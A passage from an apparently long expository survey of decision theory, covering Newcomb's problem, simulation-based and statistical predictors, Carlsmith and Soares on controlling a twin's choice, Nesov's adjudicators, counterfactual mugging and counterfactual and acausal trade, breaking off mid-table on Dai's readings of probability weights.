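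These probabilities depend on how the problem is modelled. In a second version of the example, Dorothea takes a drug that makes her choose at random a fifth of the time. One model gives her a probability of 1/3 of being herself, and another gives her 1/6. Both lead her to cooperate, which is the best policy. A modeller can always change the probabilities by adding another simulation that Theodora ignores. If Theodora really runs simulations, there is a fact about how many, and Dorothea can be uncertain which one she is. If Theodora merely thinks like her sister, the modeller chooses the numbers to give the right answer, and they don't give Dorothea an independent reason to believe she might be a simulation in Theodora's head.

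The method fails when a small change in policy can make the prediction jump. Suppose a predictor poisons your wine if your policy gives any chance of drinking it. Drinking good wine is worth 1, drinking poisoned wine is worth −100 and not drinking is worth 0. The best policy is never to drink. But suppose you expect to follow that policy. If you are the real person, the wine is safe and drinking gains you 1. If you are part of the prediction, your choice makes no difference, because the real person won't drink anyway. So a follower of CDT drinks. Cooper and colleagues prove that no reasonable self-locating beliefs can prevent this, where "reasonable" means giving some probability to being each exact copy of you that exists, and none to being in situations that never arise.

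If the predictor instead used one simulation, and you drank with probability p, your expected utility would be p(1 − p) − 100p², which is highest at p = 1/202. Drinking very occasionally would be worthwhile because the simulated you would usually not drink. CDT's reasoning works if the predictor sees only sampled choices, but goes wrong if the predictor can read the probabilities.

Another failure is more damaging, because it involves a literal simulation. You can pay $1 for one of two boxes. The predictor simulates you and puts $3 in a box that the simulation doesn't take. If you and the simulation can randomise independently, choosing a box by a coin toss gains you 50 cents on average. If your random choices always match, any box you take is empty, and you should take neither. But for a follower of CDT who expects to take neither, each box has an even chance of holding the $3, so they buy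 one. The theorems assume that you and the simulation can randomise independently, which a deterministic program and its exact copy can't do.

### Statistical predictors

The simulation argument applies only if the predictor contains something you might be. Neal describes a predictor without any such thing, which a wealthy and unscrupulous person could set up today. It sorts people into groups using ordinary facts about them. Suppose 80 per cent of people belong to a group in which 5 per cent take one box, and the rest belong to a group in which 55 per cent do. If the predictor forecasts one box for everyone in the smaller group and for a random 14 per cent of the larger, it is right 77 per cent of the time, both for people who take one box and for people who take two. To collect the data, whoever runs it would first have to convince a sample of people that it was already accurate.

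A 1992 psychology experiment by Eldar Shafir and Amos Tversky came close to this. They told 40 people that a computer program had predicted their choice from earlier answers, and 65 per cent took one box. The program didn't exist, but a simple rule applied to those answers would have predicted about 70 per cent of the choices correctly. That figure is probably too high, since Shafir and Tversky picked the rule using the same 40 people.

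Neal thinks you should take both boxes from a statistical predictor. He supports this with an "impersonal" version of the problem, in which the predictor fills everyone's opaque box if most people would take one box, and nobody's if most would take both. You don't know what the majority would do, so your choice is evidence about it and EDT can recommend taking one box. But if anyone's opaque box contains $1 million, everyone's does, so people who take both boxes always leave with $1,000 more than people who take one. The complaint that followers of CDT end up poorer than other people therefore doesn't apply in this version.

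A defender of EDT can answer that the impersonal problem removes the feature that made one-boxers rich in the original. Neal's further argument also applies to the original. Suppose that, after the prediction, you could pay to learn the fact about yourself that the predictor used. You would take both boxes whatever you learned, so you may as well save the fee and take both now. The philosopher Arif Ahmed rejected an earlier argument of this kind on the grounds that learning the fact changes the problem, because your choice is then no longer evidence about the box. His position is consistent, but it has an awkward result in a version of the smoking lesion problem where the lesion affects how people decide. According to Neal, a follower of EDT there would pay to find out whether she had the lesion, then smoke whatever the answer.

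Lewis treated a fellow prisoner as a rough simulation of you, but Neal groups the ordinary Prisoner's Dilemma with the impersonal problem. A stranger who thinks like you is equally good evidence of what anyone else of your type would do, and nobody has copied you in particular. You know which prisoner you are, so defecting is still the rational choice under CDT.

### Simulating predictors

Neal argues that very high accuracy, such as 99.99 per cent, would require a simulation. Some people's choices depend on whether a particular memory comes to mind or a pencil breaks while they are working out the odds, and a predictor could not foresee this by sorting people into groups. Against a predictor that uses simulation, CDT and EDT both recommend taking one box. CDT calculates the advantage of doing so as $499,500 whatever the predictor's accuracy R, while EDT calculates it as $999,000 × R. When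 R is close to 1, EDT's figure is about double CDT's because EDT also counts the choice that the other instance of you will probably make.

The two papers model inaccuracy differently. In Cooper and colleagues' example, a less accurate predictor simulates you less often, so you are less likely to be a simulation. Neal's predictor always runs a simulation, but the simulation sometimes chooses differently from the real person. The predictor's accuracy alone therefore doesn't determine how likely you are to be simulated.

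If Neal is right, the strong intuition in favour of taking one box when the predictor is almost perfect does not support EDT over CDT, because CDT also recommends one-boxing in the only case where such a predictor is possible. The argument is weakest when you are unsure whether the predictor runs simulations, because Neal assumes that you know. With the standard prizes, a one-in-a-thousand chance that you are in a secret simulation is enough to change CDT's recommendation. Nobody can simulate a person today, so someone facing a statistical predictor can reasonably dismiss that possibility, but a program that anyone could copy would not have the same reason to dismiss it.

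Neal also applies the distinction to Ahmed's "Newcomb insurance" problem. The opaque box holds $100 or nothing, and after choosing you must bet on whether the prediction was right. Betting that it was right wins $25 or loses $75, and betting that it was wrong wins $75 or loses $25. A follower of CDT who plans both steps together wants to bet that the prediction was wrong, but can't settle on how many boxes to take, since each tentative choice makes the other look better. One who decides step by step bets that an accurate predictor was right, and ends up $50 worse off than she would have been under another plan, whatever the prediction was. Neal answers that no statistical predictor could stay accurate for people who keep changing their minds like this, so the problem could arise only with a predictor that simulates them. In that case CDT can still be unstable, but Neal argues that reasonable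 ways of settling the choice lead to a sensible decision.

### What the simulation has to be like

You can be uncertain whether you are the simulation only if it has experiences like yours. Neal assumes functionalism, the view that a mind depends on how a system works, not what it is made of. Someone who thinks a simulation would have no experiences can reply "I am conscious, so I am real" and take both boxes. But the simulation goes through the same steps and also takes both, so the opaque box is empty. The reply also requires great confidence that simulations are not conscious. With the usual prizes, CDT recommends taking one box if you think there is even about a 0.2% chance that they are.

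The simulated person must also care about the real one's money, because they will probably stop existing soon after choosing and never receive anything themselves. If they didn't care at all, you should decide as if you were real, and CDT would recommend both boxes. Neal finds such indifference bizarre, because you are never sure that you aren't the real person, and because someone who cared nothing for a near-duplicate would have trouble explaining why they cared about their own future self. If you think you are equally likely to be real or simulated, taking one box is better as long as the simulated person values the real one's dollar at more than a tenth of a cent. In counterfactual mugging, the threshold is one cent.

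The claim that good prediction needs simulation is the most doubtful of the three. Perfect simulation of a person may be impossible, because the no-cloning theorem rules out copying an unknown quantum state exactly. Nobody knows whether a coarser copy of a brain would be good enough. Some agents are predictable without simulation, such as a philosopher who has defended taking both boxes for thirty years, or a program whose output a predictor can prove. A follower of CDT who knows there is no simulation takes both boxes.

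Cooper and colleagues suggest that an agent might identify with anything that is sure to act as it does, however the prediction works. That would extend the calculation to predictions made by proof, but it gives up the original reason for being uncertain. You could know exactly where you were and what the predictor had done, and still have to assign a probability to being its proof.

### Anthropic decision theory

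Stuart Armstrong's anthropic decision theory avoids these probabilities. An agent identifies all the decisions linked to its own, meaning those that must come out the same way, and chooses as if it controlled all of them. It weighs the possible worlds by their ordinary probabilities. Against the 75 per cent predictor, it compares $750,000 with $251,000 and does not need to know whether its chance of being simulated is a quarter or a third.

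The approach also turns part of the dispute between halfers and thirders into a question about values. Suppose that each time Beauty wakes, she can buy a ticket that pays $1 if the coin landed tails. If she wants the largest total winnings, she should pay up to 67 cents, as a thirder would, because on tails she wakes twice and buys two winning tickets. If she cares about her average winnings per awakening, she should pay only up to 50 cents, as a halfer would. Armstrong's agent can choose its bet based on what it cares about, without a view on which awakening this is.

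In counterfactual mugging, the theory recommends paying if the simulation's decision is linked to the real person's and the agent cares about the money in both outcomes of the coin toss. It can recommend this even to someone who is certain they are real. But that person would be treating the simulation's choice as under their control. Causal theorists deny that it is, and the argument that you might be the simulation didn't need this assumption.

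## Whether an agent is the same as its simulated copy

If you are certain that you are real, you can influence Omega's simulation only if you can somehow control its choice. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith argues that such control is possible, even over someone light-years away.

### The twin's whiteboard

Carlsmith asks you to imagine that you are a deterministic computer program that wants money only for itself. Someone makes a perfect copy of you, moves it light-years away and gives you both exactly the same inputs: a simulated room, a whiteboard and some markers. Each of you can either send the other $1,000,000 or take $1,000.

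In the twin Prisoner's Dilemma with perfect copies, each twin either takes a thousand dollars or sends the other a million, and they are too far apart for any signal to pass before both have chosen. Suppose a follower of causal decision theory (CDT) is 99 per cent sure that the twin will take the thousand. They value sending the million at $10,000, for the 1 per cent chance that the twin sends a million, and taking the thousand at $11,000. Carlsmith objects that $10,000 is the wrong amount to expect from sending, because if you send the million, your twin does too, and you receive a million.

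The whiteboard example illustrates the same point. If you want words to appear on your twin's whiteboard, you only have to write them on your own. If someone offered you $10 million to make the two boards differ, you would fail, however elaborate your plan, because your twin would carry out the same plan. Carlsmith concludes that you control what the twin writes, for all practical purposes.

This control is odd because your twin has it over you too. If you write "hello, this is a message from your copy", the same words appear on your board and your twin's, and it is unclear whether you have sent a message, received one or written a note to yourself. Carlsmith answers that neither twin is the other's puppet, and that each is free to write anything, though they will always write the same thing.

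One objection is that whoever made the copy is in control, not you, because the copying makes the twins match. But the copier ensured only that the twins would write the same thing on their boards, and did not choose what they would write. Another objection is that your output was already settled when you were copied. Carlsmith replies that in a deterministic world the past settles every choice, and we still think that people control what they do. That reply defends your control over what you write, but not over what your twin writes.

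Carlsmith cares less about the word "control" than about the conclusion that CDT gives bad advice here. The argument doesn't depend on your being unsure which twin you are. If you wore a blue hat and your twin wore a red one, each of you would know who you were. The hats might lead you to write different things, but if they didn't affect how you chose between the million and the thousand, you should still send the million.

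### One pattern in two places

Nate Soares, who developed FDT with Yudkowsky, thinks the twin case seems mysterious only because Carlsmith takes "you" to mean one particular body. In Soares's view, if two identical copies are having identical experiences, both are you, and no further fact makes one of them the real you. He takes "you" to mean a pattern that acts wherever it has an instance, so when you decide to write something, both copies write it, even though they are light-years apart, neither controls the other, and nothing has to travel between them.

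Soares supports this with a comparison from quantum mechanics. On the many-worlds view, if you toss a quantum coin and cover it, one future version of you will see heads and another will see tails. Before you look, it makes no sense to ask which of them you are, because they share a single past and have not yet separated. Soares guesses, with some confidence, that the same is true of identical copies. The comparison is imperfect because you have only one body before you look, whereas the twins already have two. You could accept Soares's claim about the coin and still think of the twins as two people who happen to match.

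If Soares is right, control over the past is much less strange. A pattern with an earlier and a later instance can affect whatever comes after the earlier one, including events before the later one. It can't affect anything before its earliest instance, and each instance has only ordinary effects in its own surroundings.

The hats are a problem for this account. Once you have seen a blue hat and your twin a red one, you have had different experiences, so by Soares's own test you are now two people. Yet the reason for sending the million seems just as good as before. Carlsmith also imagines that the copying changed the twin's values, so that you want to build flourishing utopias and the twin wants to make paperclips. You could hardly call this twin yourself, but Carlsmith thinks you should still cooperate if your choices are correlated closely enough and you both gain enough from cooperating.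 So the case for cooperating can't rest on being the same person, and Soares accepts that something less is enough.

### The person and the algorithm

Soares distinguishes a whole person, including memories, moods and a recent train of thought, from a decision algorithm, the much smaller part that settles a particular choice. You and a twin would write all the same things only if the twin were a copy of your whole mind, but cooperating in a Prisoner's Dilemma requires only that the twin run the same decision algorithm. People hardly ever meet copies of their minds, but they often meet others who make simple decisions the same way they do.

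Soares illustrates the difference with Omicron, Omega's little sister. Omicron can easily predict whether you will take one box or two, but not what you will draw on a whiteboard. Her head contains the result of your decision algorithm on a simple problem, though nothing in it has your memories or feels the wind on your face. Soares thinks containing that result is enough to make it an instance of the algorithm.

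The opaque box is then full because the algorithm takes one box. Soares finds it odd to add "and because I do", and explains why with an example of two calculators. You use one to check whether 7 divides 1,331, and bet on the answer. Later I use another to check whether 1,331 is prime, which includes checking whether 7 divides it. My calculation contains yours, but nobody would say that it caused your bet. Similarly, a person contains the algorithm that Omicron examined, along with much that Omicron never examined.

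Omicron also helps explain when people feel they control a prediction. Carlsmith imagines practising Newcomb's problem with toy money. You try to trick the predictor by lunging for the second box at the last moment, or by taking one box only if your next sentence has an odd number of letters. If the prediction is right every time, you begin to feel you can decide what the box contains. Only a predictor with a very detailed model of you could pass this test. Omicron would fail it, but might still be right whenever real money gave you a reason to choose sensibly. The feeling of control is weaker in that case, but Carlsmith thinks you should still take one box, because what matters is how well the prediction matches the choice you are actually making.

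Omicron must be able to predict everything the choice depends on, including which decision theory you use. A commenter on Soares's notes imagined an Omicron that can work out what CDT and FDT each recommend but can't tell which of them you will adopt. If you are still undecided, its prediction doesn't depend on which theory you adopt, and adopting one that takes a single box costs you $1,000. Soares had already acknowledged that much more of a person is involved in the decision when they are torn over Newcomb's problem than when they have made up their mind, so for undecided people "my algorithm" and "me" mean nearly the same thing.

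### Who controls whom

*Functional Decision Theory* treats the reasoning that an agent shares with her twin as the thing that chooses. The agent asks how "this very course of reasoning should conclude", knowing that her twin is following it too. *Cheating Death in Damascus*, which Soares wrote with the decision theorist Ben Levinstein, instead treats the agent as the one who chooses. It argues that because you control the output of your algorithm and your twin's algorithm is the same one, you also control the output of your twin's.

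Soares no longer puts it this way in his later notes to Carlsmith. Carlsmith identifies with the whole person, and says that if a squid-like creature ten light-years away had the same decision algorithm, it would still feel to him as though "I" controlled "something else". Soares answers that Carlsmith doesn't control the squid, because the algorithm they share governs them both. When Carlsmith asks whether people at least control their algorithm's output, Soares says that the algorithm controls the person. Soares can't make his own algorithm take two boxes, because it always picks the option with the highest utility. Anyone who thinks they could override their algorithm has misidentified it, because whatever did the overriding would be part of how they decide.

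Soares tests the two descriptions on a stag hunt, a game in which two hunters each choose to hunt a stag or a hare. Catching a stag takes both hunters, but either can catch a hare alone. Suppose a share of the stag is worth 4 to each hunter and a hare is worth 2. Each hunter sees that hunting the stag together is best and that the other sees this too, so both hunt the stag. Soares says that the same small calculation produced both choices and that neither hunter controlled the other.

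One way to check whether you control another agent's choice is to change your own for a private reason. Suppose you go after the hare because you had a bad dream about stags. The other hunter doesn't know about the dream and still goes after the stag, so you didn't control that choice. If the stag had been worth only 1, you would both have gone after hares, because the calculation would have come out differently. With Carlsmith's perfect twin, however, your choices would match even after the dream, because the twin had it too.

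Soares's own check is a richer task, in which each player must draw a picture that would make a child laugh, with a bonus if both draw the same thing. They might both try to think of the most obvious subject, but they will probably fail to match, because the task depends on tastes and memories they don't share.

Carlsmith replied that you can still feel some control over a good enough predictor, who will hunt hare if you do. Soares agreed that you control someone who watches you and copies your answer, and wanted only to separate that case from one where the other player needs to know nothing about you beyond how you handle simple games. Carlsmith thought they would soon be arguing about the best way to talk, and called Soares's way of talking coherent.

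That seems right about the advice, since both would take one box and cooperate with the twin. The stag hunt also can't show that anyone needs acausal influence, because a follower of CDT will hunt the stag if the other hunter is more than 50 per cent likely to do the same. But the two descriptions can lead to different mistakes. If you think you, the whole person, control the other hunter, you may wrongly expect your private reasons to carry over to them.

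### What counts as another instance

*Embedded Agency* describes two robots with the same source code and the same experiences, and asks whether each should act as though it were steering both. The answer there depends on where you draw the boundary around "yourself". These robots match in every respect, so they can't show which respect matters. Three possible tests for whether something is another instance of you are:

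- same experience: it has the same memories, sees the same things and thinks the same thoughts
- same code: it runs the same program as you, line for line
- same output: it gives the same answer as you to this problem

They give different results for an exact copy that receives your inputs, a program that does the same job with different code, and a guess that happens to be right:

| | Exact copy | Equivalent program | Correct guess |
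|---|---|---|---|
| Same experience | Yes | Perhaps | No |
| Same code | Yes | No | No |
| Same output | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The argument that you might be a simulation works only if the simulation has the same experience as you. But having the same experience is too strict a test for whether something shares your decision. It would exclude the twin in the red hat, and any program that reaches your answers by a shortcut without having experiences.

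Under the same-code test, the twin in the red hat counts as the same agent, but a twin whose program is a translation of yours does not. One defender of FDT imagines a Prisoner's Dilemma against such a twin, whose programming language differs from yours only in that capital and small letters have swapped meanings. You are in a red room and your twin is in a blue one. You can prove that translating a program this way never changes what it does, and that your reasoning would run the same way with "red" and "blue" exchanged. So if you cooperate, your twin does too. Yudkowsky and Soares relax the test further by counting a predictor's accurate mental picture of the agent as a "twin", which brings back MacAskill's problem of deciding when two different processes are doing the same thing.

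The same-output test is too loose, because a predictor that tossed a coin and happened to be right would pass it. It can also be too strict. Dai's two numbered copies get $10 each only if they choose differently, so their outputs don't match when they succeed, even though both run the same program and follow the same policy.

Bentham's Bulldog shows that we get contradictory advice if whether two agents are the same depends on what they actually do. If someone has been psychologically identical to you up to the moment of a Prisoner's Dilemma and then defects, you should defect too. But if you defect, the two of you are still the same, so you should have cooperated. If you cooperate, you are different, so you should defect.

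If you and the other player are both deterministic and have the same inputs, you can't choose differently, so this problem can't arise. In other cases, the solution is to settle who counts as an instance of you before anyone chooses, using the condition that ruled out the painted rock. An instance must be something that would have matched your choice whichever option you had picked. An exact copy and an equivalent program meet this condition, but a correct guess doesn't. If the other player would have defected whatever you did, they are not an instance of you, and you should defect. But the condition depends on what the other player would have done if you had chosen differently, and FDT's critics say nobody has explained that counterfactual.

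Near-copies are even harder. Bentham's Bulldog asks whether a change in your algorithm would also change your brother's, and sees no principled way to measure how similar two algorithms are. The measure shouldn't depend on whether you and your brother make similar jokes. It also can't be how often your choices agree, since FDT is supposed to ignore mere correlation.

### Starting from what the parties know

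Vladimir Nesov argues that a decision algorithm has no fixed boundary, which is a difficulty even for people who agree with Soares that the algorithm does the choosing. The same physical facts about the twins with hats can be described in two ways. If the hat's colour is built into the algorithm, you are running a blue-hat algorithm and your twin is running a different, red-hat one. If the colour is an input, you are both running one algorithm that has a policy for each colour.

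The more information an algorithm starts with, the fewer instances it has. If it starts with everything you know, you may be its only instance. With almost no information, it may have a great many instances, but it has to plan for every situation that any of them could be in, and it will run out of time or memory before it finishes. Nesov says that in practice we choose a level in between. The algorithm needs enough information to reach a decision, but little enough to be common to everyone it has to coordinate. The right level varies between groups, so no single algorithm is "yours" in all of them.

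Nesov therefore proposes starting from common knowledge, meaning what the parties all know, know that the others know, and so on. Even if they don't know everything about each other, they can base a small decision procedure, which Nesov calls an adjudicator, on whatever common knowledge they have. The adjudicator belongs to neither party, but each has an instance of it in their mind and lets it influence some of their actions.

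In the usual account of acausal coordination, P has to model Q while Q models P, and each model has to include the other. In Nesov's account, both model something much simpler, R. In the stag hunt, R might contain only the payoffs and the fact that both hunters can do the calculation. An R this simple can lead both to hunt the stag, but it helps little when they have to draw the same funny picture. Of the three, only R needs something like FDT, because it acts through both P and Q, which have no causal contact.

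This makes near-copies easier to handle. You only have to work out what you and your brother both know that bears on the choice, not how similar your algorithms are. It also means that P and Q have to commit to following R before they know its output. If each waited for the output and then decided whether to follow it, their actions would depend on the rest of their reasoning, and R would not coordinate them. Nesov compares such procedures to laws, social norms and moral principles, which govern a narrow part of many people's behaviour in the same way. R may even have aims that differ from those of P and Q, so each has to judge in advance whether following it is worthwhile.

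One critic asked how you could know that a huge, messy, distant agent will follow the procedure rather than laugh at you for wasting your resources on it. With people you can meet, you can check what they have agreed to and stop dealing with them if they break the agreement. Nesov answered that you need only follow the procedure, which must itself estimate how many others are likely to follow it, using only information available everywhere it runs. This correctly assigns the problem to the procedure but doesn't solve it. The adjudicator can coordinate parties who already have common knowledge that they will comply, but parties who have never been in contact need some other way to get that knowledge. Nesov suggests that they might find the same procedures by reasoning from similar priors, but doesn't show that they would.

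## Which world a decision affects, and trade between counterfactual agents

Nesov hopes that parties who have never been in contact can still coordinate. In counterfactual mugging, the two sides of the deal don't even occur in the same world, because the coin lands only once, and the agent pays after tails and collects after heads. If deciding to pay affects whether the agent gets the $10,000, we need to know in which world it has that effect.

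### Predictors that enact decisions

A predictor enacts a decision when it computes what an agent would do and then acts on the result in its own world. If the coin lands heads, Omega does this as follows:

1. It works out what the agent would do if asked for $100 after tails.
2. It gets the answer "pay".
3. It gives the agent $10,000 because of that answer.

All of this happens in the heads world, where each step leads to the next by ordinary causation. In the tails world, Omega asks for the money, and the agent thinks about it and hands over $100. Nothing passes between the two worlds. They share only the fact of what this agent does if asked to pay after tails. This fits the stipulation in *Counterfactual Mugging* that paying changes nothing else in reality.

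An executor who carries out a will does something similar, except that she reads her instructions and Omega has to calculate them. Omega would not be enacting anyone's decision if it predicted each decision correctly but gave everyone $10,000 regardless. Omega's act needn't resemble the decision. A decision to pay on tails leads Omega to pay the agent on heads only because Omega follows a rule that links the two. Under No-mega's rule, the agent gets nothing for the same decision.

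### One agent with several instances

In Nesov's account, the agent is an abstract computation that isn't located in any particular world. Each instance of it affects its own surroundings by ordinary causation. The computation can also affect places where it has no body, through a predictor that reasons about it. In counterfactual mugging, the computation acts through the person Omega asks for money when the coin lands tails, and through Omega when it lands heads.

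What the decision settles, according to Nesov, is which overall description of reality holds. With an accurate Omega there are two candidates:

| Description | On tails | On heads |
|---|---|---|
| The agent pays when asked | Loses $100 | Receives $10,000 |
| The agent refuses when asked | Loses nothing | Receives nothing |

Deciding selects a row without sending anything from one column to the other. Nesov distinguishes these descriptions from the branches of many-worlds quantum mechanics, since one description can contain many branches. *Decisions are not about changing the world* also connects choosing with which possible world is actual, but there choosing only reveals which one it is. The two approaches can also lead to different choices. If you have seen tails and compare single worlds, refusing leaves you $100 better off, whereas comparing whole rows can favour paying.

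The person on tails doesn't send $10,000 to anyone on heads. If they could, they should also be able to send a message the same way. Suppose that on tails you draw a card and decide to pay only if it is red, hoping to let someone on heads know its colour. On heads, Omega can work out that your rule is "pay if the card is red", but it can't apply the rule without knowing the card. It can learn the colour only by calculating which card you would have drawn, and then it doesn't need your message.

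The same limit applies within a single world. You and the distant twin in Carlsmith's example still make the same choice if a broadcast reaches you both at the same point in your deliberations. But if only you learn something, you can't use the correlation between your choices to tell your twin, and acting on it may make your choices differ.

One critic of Nesov's account objected, much as Soares did to Carlsmith, that the abstract computation, not your physical self, controls the other worlds. Nesov replied that you have the same kind of control over your own world. The only difference, on this view, is that a description of your own world mentions you explicitly, while for other worlds you have to discover that something in them depends on you. Causal theorists would reject the comparison because they think control requires causation.

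Nesov also had doubts about a harder case, in which two copies of an agent see different things and have to coordinate, like Dai's numbered copies. Dai's solution was to choose one policy for both copies in advance, but Nesov found it far from clear how a copy that has seen one thing could control a copy that has seen another. Nesov still expected a solution that didn't rely on planning in advance, because two strangers who were never one agent can face the same problem.

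Counterfactual mugging mostly avoids this difficulty. The agent has no choice to make on heads, so nobody needs to control a copy that saw heads. Omega computes the same decision that the agent makes on tails. The difficulty returns when there is a choice to make in each world, as in a trade.

### Trade between possible worlds

In acausal trade, two agents can't communicate or affect each other, but each does something the other wants because it predicts that the other will do the same. The twin Prisoner's Dilemma is a simple case, but the agents don't have to be copies or have the same aims. In 2009 Nesov suggested that agents in different possible worlds could also trade. Suppose history could have gone two ways, producing agent A in one world and agent B in the other, and each can do more for the other's aims than for its own. Judged from before the split, both do better if each works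 for the other's aims.

In *Counterfactual trade*, Owen Cotton-Barratt (writing as owencb, 2015) described a version for people who can't simulate each other. A and B are in situation X. A can easily imagine a situation Y with very similar people, A′ and B′, and B′ can just as easily imagine X. A then helps B in X, and B′ helps A′ in Y. For this to be a trade, A must care about A′, and B′ must care about B. Cotton-Barratt reasons that an unknown trading partner is usually very hard to predict, but that you can fairly easily imagine your own situation with the roles changed, and so can your partner.

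For example, Ann and Ben have farms on opposite banks of a river, and a storm is equally likely to flood either farm. Whoever stays dry can spend $100 on pumping and save the other farmer $1,000. They have never discussed this, and both will move away afterwards, so neither can repay a favour. In X, the actual world, the storm floods Ben's farm. In Y, it floods the farm of Ann′.

| World | Who pays | Who gains |
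|---|---|---|
| X: Ben's farm floods | Ann pays $100 | Ben saves $1,000 |
| Y: the farm of Ann′ floods | Ben′ pays $100 | Ann′ saves $1,000 |

Ann gets nothing back in X. Any return on her $100 goes to Ann′ in Y, and Ben′ causes it by running a pump.

Now give the two worlds equal weight, as Ann would have done before the storm. The value to Ann, counting Ann′ as herself, and the value to Ben, counting Ben′ as himself, are:

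| | Ben′ helps in Y | Ben′ doesn't help |
|---|---|---|
| Ann helps in X | $450 each | Ann −$50, Ben $500 |
| Ann doesn't help | Ann $500, Ben −$50 | $0 each |

This is a Prisoner's Dilemma split between two worlds. Ann is $50 better off if she doesn't help, whatever Ben′ does, but both do better if both help than if neither does. If they had thought of it before the storm, they could have signed an insurance contract on these terms. In counterfactual trade, agents try to get the benefits of such a contract without having signed it.

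Ann's help is worthwhile only if it makes help from Ben′ more likely. Let q be the amount by which it raises that probability, and let w be the weight she gives to Y. She should help if

w × q × $1,000 > (1 − w) × $100

With equal weights, q has to be more than 0.1. If she gives Y a weight of one quarter, q has to be more than 0.3, and if she gives it less than 1/11, even a perfect link isn't enough. If she stops giving Y any weight once she sees Ben's farm under water, she should keep her money.

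For q to be high, Ben′ has to do what Omega does in the mugging. He asks himself whether Ann would have helped if his farm had flooded, and runs the pump if he thinks she would have. If his answer depends on how Ann actually decides, he carries out her decision. But Omega's rule was fixed from the start, whereas Ann and Ben′ each decide by asking what the other would do. If each helps only when they predict that the other will, both helping and neither helping are consistent outcomes.

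### A possible source of moral rules

Cotton-Barratt pointed out that "treat others as you would like to be treated" is roughly the rule you would get by trading with the other person as they would be if your positions were reversed. This might also explain why people feel less obligation to those further away. It is easier to imagine swapping places with a neighbour than with someone in a very different community, and you can expect the neighbour to find it easier too. If Ann thinks q is 0.3 for a neighbour and 0.05 for a distant stranger, she should help the neighbour, but should help the stranger only if help that costs her $100 is worth more than $2,000 to the stranger.

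Cotton-Barratt didn't claim that this is where moral rules came from. A simpler explanation is that neighbours meet again, remember favours and belong to the same group. One commenter called counterfactual trade a convoluted way to describe helping a member of your in-group. Telling the explanations apart would require cases in which people can easily imagine changing places but have no prospect of meeting again. Cotton-Barratt thought social changes that make some situations easier to imagine might provide a test, but didn't work one out.

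More speculatively, Cotton-Barratt suggested that agents who trade with enough possible partners might end up acting on something like an average of everyone's interests. The average would favour partners with more power. People who can't or won't trade would count only to the extent that the traders care about them.

### Reversed positions and unenforced deals

"The situation in which your positions are reversed" may not describe a definite situation. A commenter gave the example of a white slaveowner in the early nineteenth-century United States. For him to change places with an enslaved person, the institutions that made one an owner and the other a slave would have to be very different, and then they would hardly be the same two people. Cotton-Barratt agreed that the description is underspecified, and answered that when a reversal is hard to imagine, people will be less confident of having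 a partner and will want a better return before they help. The reversal also needn't be exact. The slaveowner could trade with the enslaved person in a situation where that person had some other kind of power over him.

This answer makes the theory consistent but less attractive as an account of morality. The more securely one group dominates another, the harder it is to imagine their positions reversed, so the dominant group has the least reason to treat the weaker group well when that group most needs protection.

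Another commenter objected that all trade depends on enforcement. Two AIs might simulate each other and check that each had modified itself to keep the deal, but the commenter doubted that people could do anything similar. The usual defence is that prediction replaces enforcement. If Ann plans to keep her $100 while counting on Ben′ to help, a good enough predictor will foresee that and keep his money too. But Ben′ is a farmer who may know very little about how Ann would behave in a flood that never happened. Even if he predicts her correctly, q will be low if he expects help from everyone in the valley.

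When Nesov first proposed trade between possible worlds, a critic said that it was just a Prisoner's Dilemma and that Nesov had supplied no mechanism for cooperation that would also work for two prisoners in separate cells. The critic was right, so counterfactual trade can't be used as independent evidence for acausal influence. Someone who thinks the twins in the Prisoner's Dilemma should cooperate can extend the same reasoning to Ann and Ben′, but this gives people who think the twins should defect no new reason to change their minds.

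### Three views of the other world

A more basic objection is that Ben′ doesn't exist. A commenter on Cotton-Barratt's post asked how anyone can trade with a figment of their own imagination, which can't pay for anything. The answer depends on what kind of thing the other world is:

| View of Y | Who benefits if Ben′ helps | Does the view support paying Omega? |
|---|---|---|
| It exists elsewhere in a multiverse | A real person very like Ann | Only if a heads world exists too and you care about it |
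| It is merely possible but has value through the prior | Nobody who exists | Yes, if heads keeps enough weight |
| It is a device for finding good rules | Real people who follow the same rule | No, because the offer is never repeated |

**The other world exists.** A large enough universe may contain people very like Ann and Ben for whom the storm on the river went the other way. They can pay, but as two of the commenters noticed, they are real rather than counterfactual. Ann would be trading with people she can't reach.

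Researchers have studied this kind of trade in more detail under the name evidential cooperation in large worlds. Oesterheld (2017), in *Multiverse-wide Cooperation via Correlated Decision Making*, argued that if we take the values of distant agents into account, they are more likely to do the same for us. This requires only that our choice is evidence about theirs, not that we influence them, so a follower of EDT can accept the argument. The help may also come from others in a similar position rather than from the agents we help.

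Treutlein (2023), in *Modeling evidential cooperation in large worlds*, examined how the gains depend on an agent's beliefs. In one example, there are two types of agent with equal resources, and each agent can spend on its own type's aims or on the other's. Returns diminish, so that spending a share s of one's resources on an aim produces √s units of benefit. Let p be the probability that an agent gives to any other agent being of the other type. If everyone spends a share s on the other type's aims, the benefit an agent can expect from each other agent is

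(1 − p) × √(1 − s) + p × √s

which is highest when s = p²/(p² + (1 − p)²). This gives:

| p | Share spent on the other type's aims | Gain compared with no trade |
|---|---|---|
| 1/2 | 50% | 41% |
| 1/4 | 10% | 5.4% |
| 1/10 | 1.2% | 0.6% |

For small p, halving p cuts the gain to about a quarter, because partners are half as likely to exist and it is also worth offering them less. Stuart Armstrong had earlier called this a "double decrease". If returns diminish faster, as with a logarithm, the gain falls more slowly.

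The p in this calculation is the probability the agent assigns now, after its observations. An agent that knows the coin landed tails and is sure that no heads world exists anywhere has no trading partner. Nesov stipulated that the coin lands tails in nearly every quantum branch to put the agent in roughly that position.

Even if the partners exist, they have to settle on the same deal without talking. Treutlein shows that they must all maximise the same weighted sum of their utilities to reach an outcome that nobody can improve on without making someone else worse off. Oesterheld had suggested setting the weights by putting everyone's utilities on a common scale, but Treutlein objects that this can leave some agents worse off than if they had made no deal. Treutlein prefers the Nash bargaining solution, which maximises the product of the agents' gains over what they would get without an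 agreement. But the agents never negotiate, so it is unclear what "without an agreement" means. A subgroup can also sometimes do better by making a separate deal.

Treutlein also proves that agents can have consistent beliefs under which cooperating is each one's best choice, judged by the evidence the choice provides. Such beliefs exist for any deal that leaves everyone better off than acting alone. The result therefore shows that cooperation is possible for these agents, but gives them no reason to expect one deal rather than another, or any deal at all.

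**The other world is only possible.** An updateless agent can give weight to a world that it knows isn't actual. Dai (2009), in *What Are Probabilities, Anyway?*, considered four things that such weights might mean:

| Reading | Main difficulty |
|---|---|
| One possible world is real, and the weights are beliefs about which | We know nothing about what made that world real, so we have no basis for the weights |
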